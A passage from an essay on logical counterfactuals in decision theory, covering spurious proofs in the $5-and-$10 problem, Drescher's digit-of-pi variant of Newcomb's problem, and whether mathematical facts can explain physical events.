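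The arrow in these theorems is the logician's "if", which makes a sentence true whenever its first half is false. If an agent outputs 1, then "S() = 2 → world() = u" is true for every sum u, even a billion dollars. These truths do no harm by themselves, because the agent acts only on sentences it can prove. But if it could prove two different payoffs for output 2, it could prove that it will not output 2. It could then prove that output 2 pays any sum, and it would output 2 to collect the largest. The proof system would then have proved something false, namely that the agent will not output 2. This can't happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and the search is long enough.

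So the agent can compare options that contradict its own code without deriving the contradiction. Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), calls the useful theorems "moral arguments". To the agent, they look like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although all but one of the worlds are impossible. This partly answers the physical theorist who asked how anyone could reason from a false product. The agent can reason from a false output because it has not yet proved which outputs are false.

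Probabilities are harder to control than proofs, as a commenter under Slepnev's post showed. Suppose that output 1 pays $1,000 and output 2 pays $5. A bad subroutine assigns 99% probability to "if S outputs 1, it gets $1" and 99% to "if S outputs 2, it gets $5". The agent outputs 2 and gets $5, and both sentences are true. So Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine could lead the agent to a terrible choice even if every sentence it rated as likely was true.

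### The choice between $5 and $10

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about takes only one action, so it isn't obvious what it means for that action to be better than the others, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains. A simple example shows how this can go wrong for proof-based agents. The agent may take $5 or $10, and the world program pays whatever it takes. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* reproduces the code. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

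(S() = 5 → world() = x) and (S() = 10 → world() = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

This looks safe, but it falls foul of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a formal system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing". The reasoning then runs as follows:

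1. Suppose that X has a proof within the agent's reach.
2. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of X is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of X is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Hence if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 4 for itself, so it proves this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5.

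Every sentence the agent has proved is true, but the theorem about the $10 is true only because the agent acted on it. Logicians and programmers call such a theorem spurious.

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the danger, and built a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In that case, an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) gets its proofs from a separate program that looks only for a spurious one. *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* attributes the failure to the combination of this selective search and the agent's readiness to act on the proofs it receives. The agent in the example above has a milder form of the same bias, because it keeps searching after it finds a proof that $10 is better. Slepnev adds that the failure could also arise by accident. If the world program does a long calculation before it pays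 the $10, a non-spurious proof has to include the steps of that calculation, while a spurious one can skip them. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first may then find the spurious one.

### Repairs

Under Nesov's repair, the agent first checks whether the system proves that it will not take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A sound system then cannot prove that the agent will refuse the $10, because the agent would take the $10 and make the proven statement false. The system can prove from the world program's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could combine the two proofs to prove that the agent refuses the $10. Since it cannot prove that, it cannot prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, and the agent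 takes the $10. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

To apply the rule without limits, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a given sentence has a proof of any length. No computer can replace it. *A model of UDT without proof limits* combines the rule with a preference for shorter proofs. The rule also keeps the agent ignorant of its own decision, an idea with a precedent in philosophy. In *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposed a ban on circular choices, modelled on the principles Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes. He drew from it limits on how far a chooser may predict her own choice. Nesov gets such a limit by making sure that the prediction would be false. He discusses the rule further in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*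 (2012).

Another repair is for the agent to stop comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that takes any action it can prove will earn at least a set amount, say $7. A spurious proof cannot mislead this agent, because it acts only on theorems about the action it then takes. If it proved that taking $5 earns at least $7, it would take $5 and the theorem would be false. The agent loses this protection if it has a fallback option and looks for a proof that another action is better, because it must then reason about a fallback it may not take.

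The agent in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* searches for the best payoff first. It looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and acts on the first proof it finds. In the choice between $5 and $10, it finds the proof that taking the $10 earns $10 and stops. This agent also relies only on a theorem whose "if" clause it makes true. But it needs a list of possible payoffs and must be able to prove things about them, which is rarely possible outside toy problems.

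Occasional random actions also prevent an agent from proving that it will refuse the $10, but they cause a problem when a predictor simulates a copy of the agent. Suppose that the agent and the copy each normally take one box, but err independently once in a thousand times. If the agent takes both boxes, it has erred, but the copy almost certainly has not. The box is then almost certainly full, so taking both looks better. To avoid this, the two must err together, and someone has to specify which processes are copies, which is much like drawing the graph.

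None of this shows that provable consequences are always the right ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where option 1 pays $10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and nothing if they aren't, while option 2 pays $5. The agent takes option 1 only if those axioms prove that it pays $10. Mathematicians generally accept that the axioms are consistent, so intuitively the agent would get $10 from option 1.

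But suppose the agent takes option 1. Then the axioms prove that option 1 pays $10 and that the agent takes it, since the agent's steps can be checked in arithmetic. So they prove that the agent gets $10, and hence that they themselves are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency, and with inconsistent axioms option 1 pays nothing. The axioms therefore prove "if the agent takes option 1, it gets nothing", and the agent takes the $5. Playing chicken would not expose this theorem, because the axioms never prove that the agent refuses option 1. Comparing proof lengths would not expose it either, because the intuitive answer has no proof. The example is contrived, but it shows that logical implication and "what would happen if" can differ even without the trick in the $5 and $10 case.

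### Conditioning on one's own output

Most deciders have to manage with probabilities. Dai described his theory as an evidential counterpart to Yudkowsky's: add "S has this output" as a provisional axiom, revise all other probabilities accordingly, and see how good the result is. In its simplest form, the rule picks the output a that maximises

Σ u × P(world() = u | S() = a)

Unlike the ordinary evidential rule, this one has the decider condition on the result of the abstract computation as well as on her physical act. Unlike functional decision theory, it uses no intervention and so needs no graph. The philosopher Melissa Fusco explains that conditioning is also the standard rule for learning, in which someone who learns a fact adopts the probabilities she previously held conditional on it. Causal theorists generally suppose an act by another method, imaging, which moves the probability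 of each possible world to the most similar world in which the agent performs the act.

Conditioning handles the standard cases well. In Newcomb's problem, S outputting 1 is excellent evidence that the simulation also output 1. Two exact copies cooperate for the same reason. A proof-based agent is the limiting case, because if it proves that output a yields payoff u, then u has probability 1 conditional on a, provided a has nonzero probability.

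That proviso brings back the $5 and $10 problem. A conditional probability is a ratio, P(world() = u and S() = a) divided by P(S() = a), and it is undefined if the decider is certain she will not output a. If she gives a a small positive probability, the ratio is defined but can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a program that cannot fully check its own code calculates that it would take the $10 only if it had a certain bug, which would also make it lose the money 60% of the time. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is $4, so it takes the $5. An intervention would cut the output off from the code that produces it, and the expected payoff would be the full $10.

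The best reason to keep something like a graph is that it lets a decider screen off causes that her decision does not affect, such as the gene for chewing gum. This was one answer when Dai asked what advantage the causal version had. Yudkowsky suspected that this advantage might vanish once the theory was updateless, as it does in MacDermott and colleagues' table. But conditioning on an output changes the probability of every mathematical statement correlated with it, including some that no decision could plausibly control, such as the value of a digit of pi.

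## Which mathematical facts change with the decision

In 2010 Gary Drescher found that timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky had then described it, implied that a chooser could control a digit of pi. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* presents his example, which uses transparent boxes but changes the rule for filling the second one.

The predictor runs two calculations. D is an infallible simulation of the chooser, and it comes out true if she takes only the second box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. E comes out true if a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the position of the digit at random, so far along that the chooser cannot work it out and can only give E a probability of 0.1. The predictor then fills the second box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true, a condition that logicians write as "D xor E":

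| | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would take one box | empty | full |
| Would take both boxes | full | empty |

The box in the simulation is always full, whatever the predictor later puts in the real one, so the simulation never depends on its own result. The chooser knows all this and sees a full box. She also badly wants the digit to be zero. Wei Dai set the value of a zero at a billion dollars when he worked through the case.

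### Inferring the digit from the choice

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* tells a decider to treat her choice as determining the output of her own computation and of every computation that depends on it. Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends on" meant here. Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on the decider's if supposing various outputs for hers lets us infer new facts about its output, given what we have worked out so far. By this definition D depends on the choice, as it should. Unfortunately, so does E:

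1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. If she takes one box, D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero.
3. If she takes both boxes, D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.

Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,001,000 plus a billion for the digit, so she takes both. The billion makes the mistake obvious, but she would make it even without the billion. Since D and E change together, the box stays full whichever option she supposes, so taking both would still be worth $1,000 more.

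One reader thought the problem was only verbal. In Yudkowsky's sense, the reader argued, the acidity of water "depends on" a litmus test because we can infer the acidity from the colour of the paper, and using the word that way seems harmless. Drescher replied that the word has consequences in the theory, because whatever depends on the choice changes when the decider supposes a different choice.

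He also asked readers to imagine many trials, each with a different chooser and a different digit. With a thousand choosers of each kind, the expected numbers are:

| | Digit is zero | Box is full | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who would take one box | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 1,000 who would take both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two-boxers get no more zeros than anyone else, and far fewer full boxes. Another participant pointed out that every two-boxer who sees the million does have a zero, which suggests that the chooser joins that group by taking both boxes. In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher answers that she doesn't if taking both would probably have meant an empty box, even though she can see that the box is full. He adds that this is the old dispute about transparent boxes.

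His verdict that she should take one box therefore depends on a view that many decision theorists reject. Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes when they are transparent, because that guarantees an extra $1,000. But the opposite intuition is fairly common. Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also covered transparent boxes.

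A small change to the story separates the two disputes. Suppose the first box contains a $1,000 debt instead of cash, so that taking both boxes leaves the chooser $1,000 poorer. A causal decider now takes only the million, and so does anyone who would have taken one box before. Someone would take the debt as well only if she thought she influenced the digit or was willing to pay for good news about it.

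The *termite dilemma*, another name for the blackmail letter on which functional and evidential deciders disagree, already has this structure. Paying costs the owner $1,000 and is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't affect the termites, so hardly anyone would draw an arrow from the payment to them. Similarly, if Drescher's predictor had used a ten-sided die instead of a digit, the timeless graph would have had an arrow from the die to the box and none in the other direction. The digit seems to depend on the choice only because both are results of computations, and it is hard to see why that should matter.

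### The updateless calculation

Dai wrote the case as a world program. His agent S compares two policies for what to do when it sees the million. Under both policies, it takes the $1,000 if it sees an empty box.

- **One box.** If the digit is zero, the second box is empty and S gets $1,000 plus the billion. Otherwise S gets $1,000,000. The expected value is 0.1 × $1,000,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,100.
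- **Both boxes.** If the digit is zero, the second box is full and S gets $1,001,000 plus the billion. Otherwise S gets $1,000. The expected value is 0.1 × $1,001,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,101,000.

S takes one box, which is better by $799,100. The billion adds $100,000,000 to each total, so it doesn't affect the choice, and it shouldn't, because S cannot influence it.

S avoids the mistake because it does not use its observation of the full box when it works out what depends on its output. Its output and the digit were unrelated until it learned that exactly one of D and E was true. Drescher called the solution elegant but worried about who decides which facts count as input. S sets its input aside but keeps whatever the modeller builds into the world program or leaves as background knowledge. If its programmers had written "D xor E" among its axioms, S could have inferred the digit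 from its output, as the timeless decider did, so the advice would depend on where the programmers had stored the fact.

### A boundary around finished computations

Yudkowsky wanted to fix the problem while keeping the causal graph. One option was a full graph of which mathematical facts make others true. He preferred to treat mathematical knowledge gained by observation differently from that gained by reasoning, since the chooser knows "D xor E" only because she saw a box. Under his rule, once a computation finishes somewhere in the physical model, the modeller draws a causal boundary around it. The computation then counts as a physical event, and causal arrows lead from it to everything later.

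In Drescher's case, this gives a graph with the following parts:

- A logical link joins the chooser's output to D, because they are results of the same reasoning.
- An arrow runs from D to the simulator's physical result.
- An arrow runs from E to the physical result of the module that computes the digit.
- Arrows run from both physical results to the box.

If the chooser sets her output to "both boxes", D changes through the logical link, and the simulator's result and the box change with it. E stays the same, because the only path to it runs backwards from the box. The full box is still evidence about the digit, as a burglar alarm can be evidence of an earthquake, but changing the box doesn't change the digit, just as disconnecting the alarm doesn't prevent the earthquake.

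Yudkowsky uses the alarm to show how causes differ from logical relations, which have no direction. "If not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" are all equivalent. He therefore proposes keeping mathematical uncertainty in one part of the graph, where inferences run both ways, and building the physical part on top of it with one-way arrows.

Without a rule of this kind, a decision would seem to control almost anything. Someone who has simulated the chooser could tell her that either she will take one box or it is raining in Lima, but not both. She could then infer the weather in Lima from her choice. Yudkowsky's own examples are the rain outside and the price of fish, linked to a decision "via the magic of xor". His principle is roughly that D can control something only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already computed D.

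### Agent X

The rule also solves a problem Yudkowsky did not have in mind when he proposed it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a reliable predictor tells a player that she will make the same decision as Agent X. If X is her copy, she should cooperate. But X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor might have simulated her, found that she defects, and noticed the match.

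Under the rule, the result of the simulation and the word on the paper are separate causes of the announcement. If she had decided differently, the predictor would have found no match, but the word on the paper would still be "Defect". So she should defect. If instead she has read two programs and can prove that they return the same output without learning what it is, there is no boundary, because nobody has computed the output yet. Supposing that she cooperates then means supposing that the other program does too.

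Several participants disagreed. One argued that the reason for the match is irrelevant once she knows about it, because either both cooperate or both defect, and she should choose the better pair. Another replied that if a predictor announced that her answer would match some digit of pi, that would not let her choose the digit. This seems right about the paper, but she usually will not know what X is.

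In that case it matters when the predictor would make the announcement. Suppose it simulates her hearing the announcement, and makes it whenever it would be true. Suppose also that she defects if she hears nothing. With the payoffs of the earlier dilemma (5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 when only one defects), her policy earns:

| X is | Cooperate on hearing it | Defect on hearing it |
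|---|---|---|
| Her copy | 5 | 1 |
| A paper marked "Defect" | 1 | 1 |
| A paper marked "Cooperate" | 5 | 6 |

If she would cooperate on hearing the announcement, the announcement would be false of the paper marked "Defect", so the predictor says nothing and she defects as usual. Cooperating is the better policy as long as copies are more than a quarter as common as papers marked "Cooperate". One participant had said that he would cooperate because it wins if X is correlated with him and loses nothing otherwise. He was right except about the papers marked "Cooperate". She can use the boundary rule to identify correctly what her decision would change for each kind of X, but the rule doesn't include comparing policies before she hears the announcement. The same omission causes trouble in Drescher's case.

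### Learning from the full box

The rule keeps the digit fixed, but the chooser still has to estimate the probability that it is zero. Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals give that estimate. Let p be the probability she assigned, before looking, to taking one box if she saw the million.

**Update on what she has seen.** The box can be full because D is true and the digit is not zero, which had probability 0.9p, or because D is false and the digit is zero, which had probability 0.1(1 − p). The probability that the digit is zero is now

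e = 0.1(1 − p) / (0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p)

**Set her output.** This makes D true for one box and false for both boxes. It leaves e unchanged.

**Recompute the box.** If she would take one box, the second box is full when the digit is not zero. If she would take both, it is full when the digit is zero. As before, she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty. The expected winnings are

- one box: (1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,000
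- both boxes: e × $1,001,000 + (1 − e) × $1,000

The billion adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Taking one box is better when e is less than 999/1999, or just under one half, which requires p to exceed about 0.10.

| p | e | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.7% | $84,250 | $917,667 |
| 0.10 | 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0.50 | 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
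| 0.90 | 1.2% | $987,817 | $13,195 |

The threshold is close to 0.10 because that was the probability of a zero. If the box is full, either she takes one box and has a nonzero digit, or she takes both and has a zero. The rule recommends the choice she makes in the more likely of these two cases.

So the boundary rule corrects the mistake about pi without guaranteeing the choice that Drescher wanted. A chooser who is nearly sure that she takes both boxes will conclude that the digit is probably zero, and that if she were a one-boxer, the second box would probably have been empty. So she takes both. A chooser who is nearly sure that she takes one box likewise reasons her way to one box. Nothing in the rule gets people out of the first group, even though, leaving out the billion, they win $101,000 on average over all digits, while people in the second group win $900,100.

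The updateless calculation avoids this by skipping the first step, so e stays at 10% whatever p is. A decider who follows Spohn's early advice assigns no probability to her own acts, so she cannot complete the first step. She would have to ignore what the full box suggests about the digit, and would then agree with the updateless decider.

In the termite dilemma, the owner's expectations about her own choice don't cause this problem. Someone who pays is worse off than someone who refuses at every probability of termites below 1, so the owner should refuse regardless of what she expected to do. In Drescher's case, the chooser's expectations matter because the digit determines which of her choices would have filled the box.

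The same reliance on self-prediction can leave a decider with no stable recommendation. In a puzzle from Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher, someone must pick red or green. She learns that a simulation of her, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. If she expects to pick red, she infers that green is right and should switch, but once she expects to pick green, she infers that red is right. Yudkowsky thinks the puzzle is unsolvable and should stay so. Drescher treated it as a toss-up. Dai found it easy to analyse with a world program, but in the version he settled on, the player dies even with the best policy.

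### Theorem provers and the universe as a computer

Yudkowsky asked Drescher for a case where a decider wrongly infers E from D by mathematical reasoning alone, without observing anything that depends on both. Drescher doubted that mathematical reasoning and observation were distinct. If someone uses an automatic theorem prover to learn that a conjecture is true, she could be said to have learned it by mathematics, which the machine did for her, or by observation, because she read the result on a screen. If it counts as observation, and she may not use observed mathematics to find out what depends on her choice, she will miss real dependencies. For example, she would have to ignore a printed proof that the predictor's program is equivalent to hers.

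This objection refutes a cruder repair that another participant suggested, which forbids every inference from one mathematical fact to another by way of a physical fact. Yudkowsky's narrower version applies only to mathematical knowledge that the decider gains by observing something downstream of her own output, or of what her output implies. She can therefore use a prover's report that two programs are equivalent if the prover established this without running either of them. But if the prover established "D xor E" by working out D, she must treat its report the same way as seeing the box.

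Under the narrower version, how someone came to know a fact matters more than whether they read it on a screen. But a short calculation can replace a long one, as the story about Gauss illustrates, and a prover might establish what the chooser will do from some general feature of her program. The rule doesn't specify whether D has "finished computing" in these cases.

Drescher's other objection concerns the universe as a whole. Suppose the predictor has simulated the universe in enough detail to show that its laws and initial conditions lead to $1,000,000 in this box. The predictor tells the chooser this while her eyes are closed, so she knows this fact without having seen the money. One can also think of the universe as a computer working out its own consequences, so that every observation is a piece of mathematical reasoning.

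A defender of the rule could answer that any such calculation includes a step that settles the simulated choice and a later step that settles the box, and that the boundary can go between them. This works for a simulation that proceeds moment by moment. However, it treats the steps of a calculation as causes and effects, so the defender now needs an order among mathematical facts. The distinction between reasoning and observation had seemed to make such an order unnecessary.

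Drescher also suspected that the reasoning was circular. He asked in what sense the box "depends on" the decision. Yudkowsky's original definition covered only dependence between computations, and the box is not a computation. The graph's arrows cannot define this dependence either, because a modeller must already know what depends on what to draw them. The alternative was a full graph of mathematical facts, but Drescher thought that making it precise would amount to solving the whole problem of which facts to hold fixed when supposing a different choice. Yudkowsky admitted that his boundary rule looked "a bit ad-hoc" and hoped that it was a special case of something more elegant.

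A variant of Drescher's story seems to be the example Yudkowsky asked for. Suppose the chooser can compute the digit after all, and her program takes both boxes if the digit is zero and one box otherwise. Whatever the digit is, exactly one of D and E is then true, so the second box is always full. She wins 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,100 on average, while someone who always takes one box averages $900,100.

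Anyone who reads her program can infer from "she takes both boxes" that the digit is zero, without looking at a box or at anything else that depends on her choice. Yet control runs only from the digit to the choice. If inferences in the mathematical part of the graph run both ways, setting her output to "both boxes" changes the digit. A causal boundary cannot prevent this, because the inference never passes through a physical event. Timeless decision theory could cut her output off from the digit, as it does from the rest of the calculation that produces the output. But it would then have to treat the digit as prior to the output, which gives at least some mathematical relations a direction.

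### A game where the inference is needed

Another objection in the thread comes from a game in which refusing to infer a mathematical fact costs the player money. She picks a number C, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A hidden computation E has also produced 0, 1 or 2, and D is a perfect prediction of her pick. She wins

10^((E + C) mod 3) dollars

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, so the prize is $1, $10 or $100. Before she picks, a display shows her (E − D) mod 3.

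Suppose the display shows 0. Then E equals D, which equals her pick. She wins $1 if she picks 0, $100 if she picks 1, and $10 if she picks 2, which makes the sum 4. So she should pick 1. In general, she should add 1 to the displayed number, going back to 0 after 2. If she may not infer anything about E from the display, all three values of E are equally likely, and any pick is worth ($1 + $10 + $100) / 3 = $37.

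This looks like a vindication of the reasoning that went wrong in Drescher's case, since she seems to choose E by choosing her number. But the best policy works just as well if E is fixed throughout:

| E | Display | Her pick | Sum | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | $100 |

The display contains information about both E and her pick, and she can separate the two because she knows her own policy. A player who picks the displayed number always wins $1, and one who adds 2 to it always wins $10. An updateless decider compares such policies and finds the one that wins $100, without supposing that she could change E.

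The boundary rule doesn't forbid the inference either, because she can make it in the first of Pearl's steps. The following reasoning ignores the complication that a different pick would also have changed the display. If the display shows 0, she infers that E equals the pick she expects to make. The only pick she can expect to make and still find best is 1. If she expects to pick 0, 2 would be better, and if she expects to pick 2, 0 would be better. However, if she considers all three picks equally likely, each is worth $37, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer one. The game is therefore a counterexample to a complete ban on learning about E from the display, but against Yudkowsky's rule it only raises the difficulty about p again.

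One participant asked whether the game was well defined, and its proposer replied that for every value of E there is a consistent display. This is true of the policies above but not of all others. Suppose a player doubles the displayed number and picks the remainder after division by 3. The display and her pick then always add up to a multiple of 3, so no display is consistent with E being 1 or 2. Drescher's case avoids this problem because D concerns only what the chooser would do on seeing a full box.

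### What would settle the matter

In functional decision theory, the modeller supplies the graph by hand, so she can leave out the arrow to Drescher's digit, as Yudkowsky and Soares leave out any arrow to the termites. This gives the right recommendation, but it doesn't explain how a decider who had to draw her own graph would know to omit the arrow.

Drescher's later problem, "agent simulates predictor", suggests that defining dependence as inference can also leave out facts that a chooser would want to include. The chooser in this version of Newcomb's problem has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before she decides. Once she knows the prediction, she can no longer learn anything about it by supposing a different choice, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by reasoning about her program, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A chooser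 with less computing power might have taken one box and got the million. Drescher credits Dai and others with finding the same difficulty earlier in prisoner's dilemmas.

One reply was that the prediction does not depend on the choice, as updateless decision theory defines dependence. Drescher agreed about the definition, but objected that a theory's use of a definition does not show that the definition is right for making decisions. Someone else proposed that the chooser commit to one box before she finishes simulating the predictor, so that the predictor can prove what she will do. Drescher asked what would happen if she had to hand over a complete simulation of the predictor before answering. The proposer conceded that the algorithm would then need another change.

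Causal theorists face a similar question about physical facts. According to Schwarz, most people think a causal theorist is in trouble if she denies that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same had she chosen differently. Dmitri Gallow has argued that she can accept that they would have been the same, along with the other intuition that seems to conflict with this, but Schwarz is not convinced. Holding a digit of pi fixed is easier to justify, since no one thinks a different choice would require a different value of pi. But the output of a deterministic program is as fixed as the digit, as Yudkowsky himself points out about D and E, and a decider has to let the output vary while holding the digit fixed.

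The strongest evidence for an account of dependence would be a procedure that takes the programs involved as input and computes which results vary with the decider's output. It would have to let exact copies vary together and keep Drescher's digit fixed, whether the chooser sees the full box, hears a theorem about it or has the fact among her axioms. The digit would also have to stay fixed when her own program uses it, and the procedure's answers could not depend on what she already expected herself to do. If a procedure met these conditions without a hand-written list of dependencies, the causal boundary rule would either follow from something more general or be unnecessary. If every procedure that met them needed the list, the graph could record a theorist's opinion about what a decision changes but could not justify it.

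## Whether a mathematical fact can make a physical difference

A theorist who has listed everything that varies with a decision still has to explain what the entries mean. In the graph of the two calculators, an arrow runs from the product of 678 and 987 to the screen in Mongolia. This arrow could be read in three ways. On the uncertainty reading, it means that learning the product would change what an observer expects to see on the screen. On the counterfactual reading, it means that if the product had been different, the screen would have shown a different number. On the influence reading, it means that the product really influences the screen, as pressing a key does.

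### An arrow about uncertainty

Yudkowsky adopts the uncertainty reading and denies that the output node stands for a Platonic object. He claims that "our uncertainty about computation exhibits causelike behavior", meaning that it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about ordinary causes. He compares the product with the calculator. Fundamental physics contains particles but no calculators, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" predicts well. The comparison is limited because a product doesn't consist of anything, while a calculator consists of particles, so its node stands for physical facts that have effects.

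Still, the product closely resembles a cause of what the screen shows. Suppose the machine in Mongolia has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it show the wrong candidate. Before the inspector reads the screen, learning that the machine is faulty would not change her beliefs about the product. Once she has seen 669168 on the screen, learning of the fault would let her conclude that the product is 669186. Rain and the sprinkler are related in the same way: if we know that the season is dry, they are independent until we learn that the pavement is wet. If the arrow ran from the screen to the product, the fault would be irrelevant to the product once the inspector had read the screen. Instead it becomes relevant, so the arrow that represents her uncertainty must run from the product to the screen.

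It does not follow that anyone may intervene on the product. In Pearl's system, setting a variable and learning its value give the same probabilities for everything downstream once we know all of the variable's direct causes:

P(Y | do(X = x), parents of X) = P(Y | X = x, parents of X)

Because the product has no parents in Yudkowsky's graph, the inspector can take "set the product to 669168" to mean "suppose you learned that it is 669168", which the uncertainty reading covers.

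A decider's output does have parents, such as her beliefs, her desires and the values of her options. Timeless decision theory conditions on her starting state. If she then knows all the parents but is still uncertain of the output, setting the output is again equivalent to learning it. The two differ for the program that would suspect a bug if it took the $10, because it doesn't know all the parents of its output. They also differ for an agent already certain of its own choice, because it cannot condition on any other. Under the theory, both agents suppose the output anyway, but no fact about their uncertainty determines what they should then expect. The uncertainty reading therefore supports only the conclusions a decider could reach by conditioning on her own output, and an intervention that goes further needs the counterfactual reading.

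An experiment can supply what is missing when the variables are physical. Researchers flip a coin to decide which patients get a drug, because whatever moves the coin has nothing to do with the patients' health. Yudkowsky calls this "Markovizing" the trial, since it depends on independence rather than randomness. A pseudo-random algorithm works equally well, unless someone has already used it with the same starting number to assign the same patients in an earlier trial. Researchers can't run this kind of experiment on a mathematical fact such as the value of 678 × 987, because they can't set that value with a coin flip.

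### The case against influence

Most philosophers reject the influence reading outright. Causes are normally events, and a number has no location and never happens. A theorem that nobody has proved changes no one's mind. Writing a proof can change minds, but writing is a physical event.

The influence would also be redundant, because the state of the circuits and the laws of nature already determine which parts of the screen light up. If the product made any further difference, a fully inspected calculator would sometimes behave differently from what physics predicts. The comparison with headaches doesn't help here either, because a product doesn't depend on any circuit the way a headache depends on the brain.

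In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf showed that this inertness makes mathematical knowledge hard to explain. Taken at face value, "678 × 987 = 669186" is a truth about abstract objects. According to a theory popular at the time, knowing a fact requires some causal connection with it. Together these imply that nobody knows any arithmetic. Many philosophers responded by giving up the causal theory, but Hartry Field later restated the problem without it. He argued that mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts too reliably for coincidence, so anyone who believes in abstract numbers must explain the match.

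This is much the same demand as the one that led to the output node. An arrow of real influence from the product to a mathematician's belief would meet it, but an arrow that only records our uncertainty would not, because it only says that we expect the match. For calculators, however, there is an explanation that needs no influence. A machine can multiply 678 by 987 in parts:

- 678 × 7 = 4,746
- 678 × 80 = 54,240
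- 678 × 900 = 610,200
- 4,746 + 54,240 + 610,200 = 669,186

The engineers built circuits whose physical steps match the steps of multiplication, down to the addition of single digits, and they could test the small steps one at a time. The screen shows the right number because the circuits follow the right rules. But it is a mathematical fact that these rules give the product, so mathematics is still part of the explanation even if it causes nothing.

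### Explanation without influence

The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. She would fail whatever method she tried, even under different laws of nature. Lange concludes that such an explanation works by showing that the outcome was inevitable, in a stronger sense than the laws of nature could make it.

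Carl Craver and Mark Povich object that this kind of necessity has no direction. If a mother shares all her strawberries equally among three children, it follows just as strictly that she did not have 23, but her sharing them equally doesn't explain why she didn't. The direction seems to come from the physical facts, since the number of strawberries affects how the sharing goes and not the reverse. The natural counterfactual is also physical: if she had had 24, each child would have got eight.

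A case from biology has had more influence on the debate. Alan Baker presented it in *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations Of Physical Phenomena?*, where he argues that the mathematics in some scientific explanations is explanatory in its own right. Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years and others every 17. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, give the explanation in four parts. The environment limits the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, the cicadas' predators also have periodic life cycles, 13 and 17 are prime, and prime cycles coincide least often with other cycles of nearby length. The table shows how this works for predators with cycles of two and three years, if all the animals start in the same year:

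| Cicada cycle | Meets the 2-year predator every | Meets the 3-year predator every |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| 13 years | 26 years | 39 years |
| 14 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| 15 years | 30 years | 15 years |
| 16 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| 17 years | 34 years | 51 years |
| 18 years | 18 years | 18 years |

With any cycle except 13 or 17, the cicadas meet at least one of the predators every time they emerge.

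Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, answers objections to the cicada example and uses it to argue that numbers exist. If we should believe in whatever our best scientific explanations require, and some of them require numbers, we should believe in numbers. Numbers would still not be causes, since predators ate the insects. In *Mathematical Spandrels*, he adds that both cycle lengths are sums of two perfect squares, 13 being 4 + 9 and 17 being 1 + 16. Explaining why takes fairly sophisticated mathematics, though this property presumably never benefited the cicadas. Others doubt that examples can decide whether numbers exist. Knowles and a co-author think the debate has reached an impasse, with each side trading intuitions about the same cases.

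Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had already described how a property might explain an event without helping to produce it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass by hitting it, but the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost bound to hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program that ensures a result while electrical events produce it. Aidan Lyon has applied the idea to mathematics.

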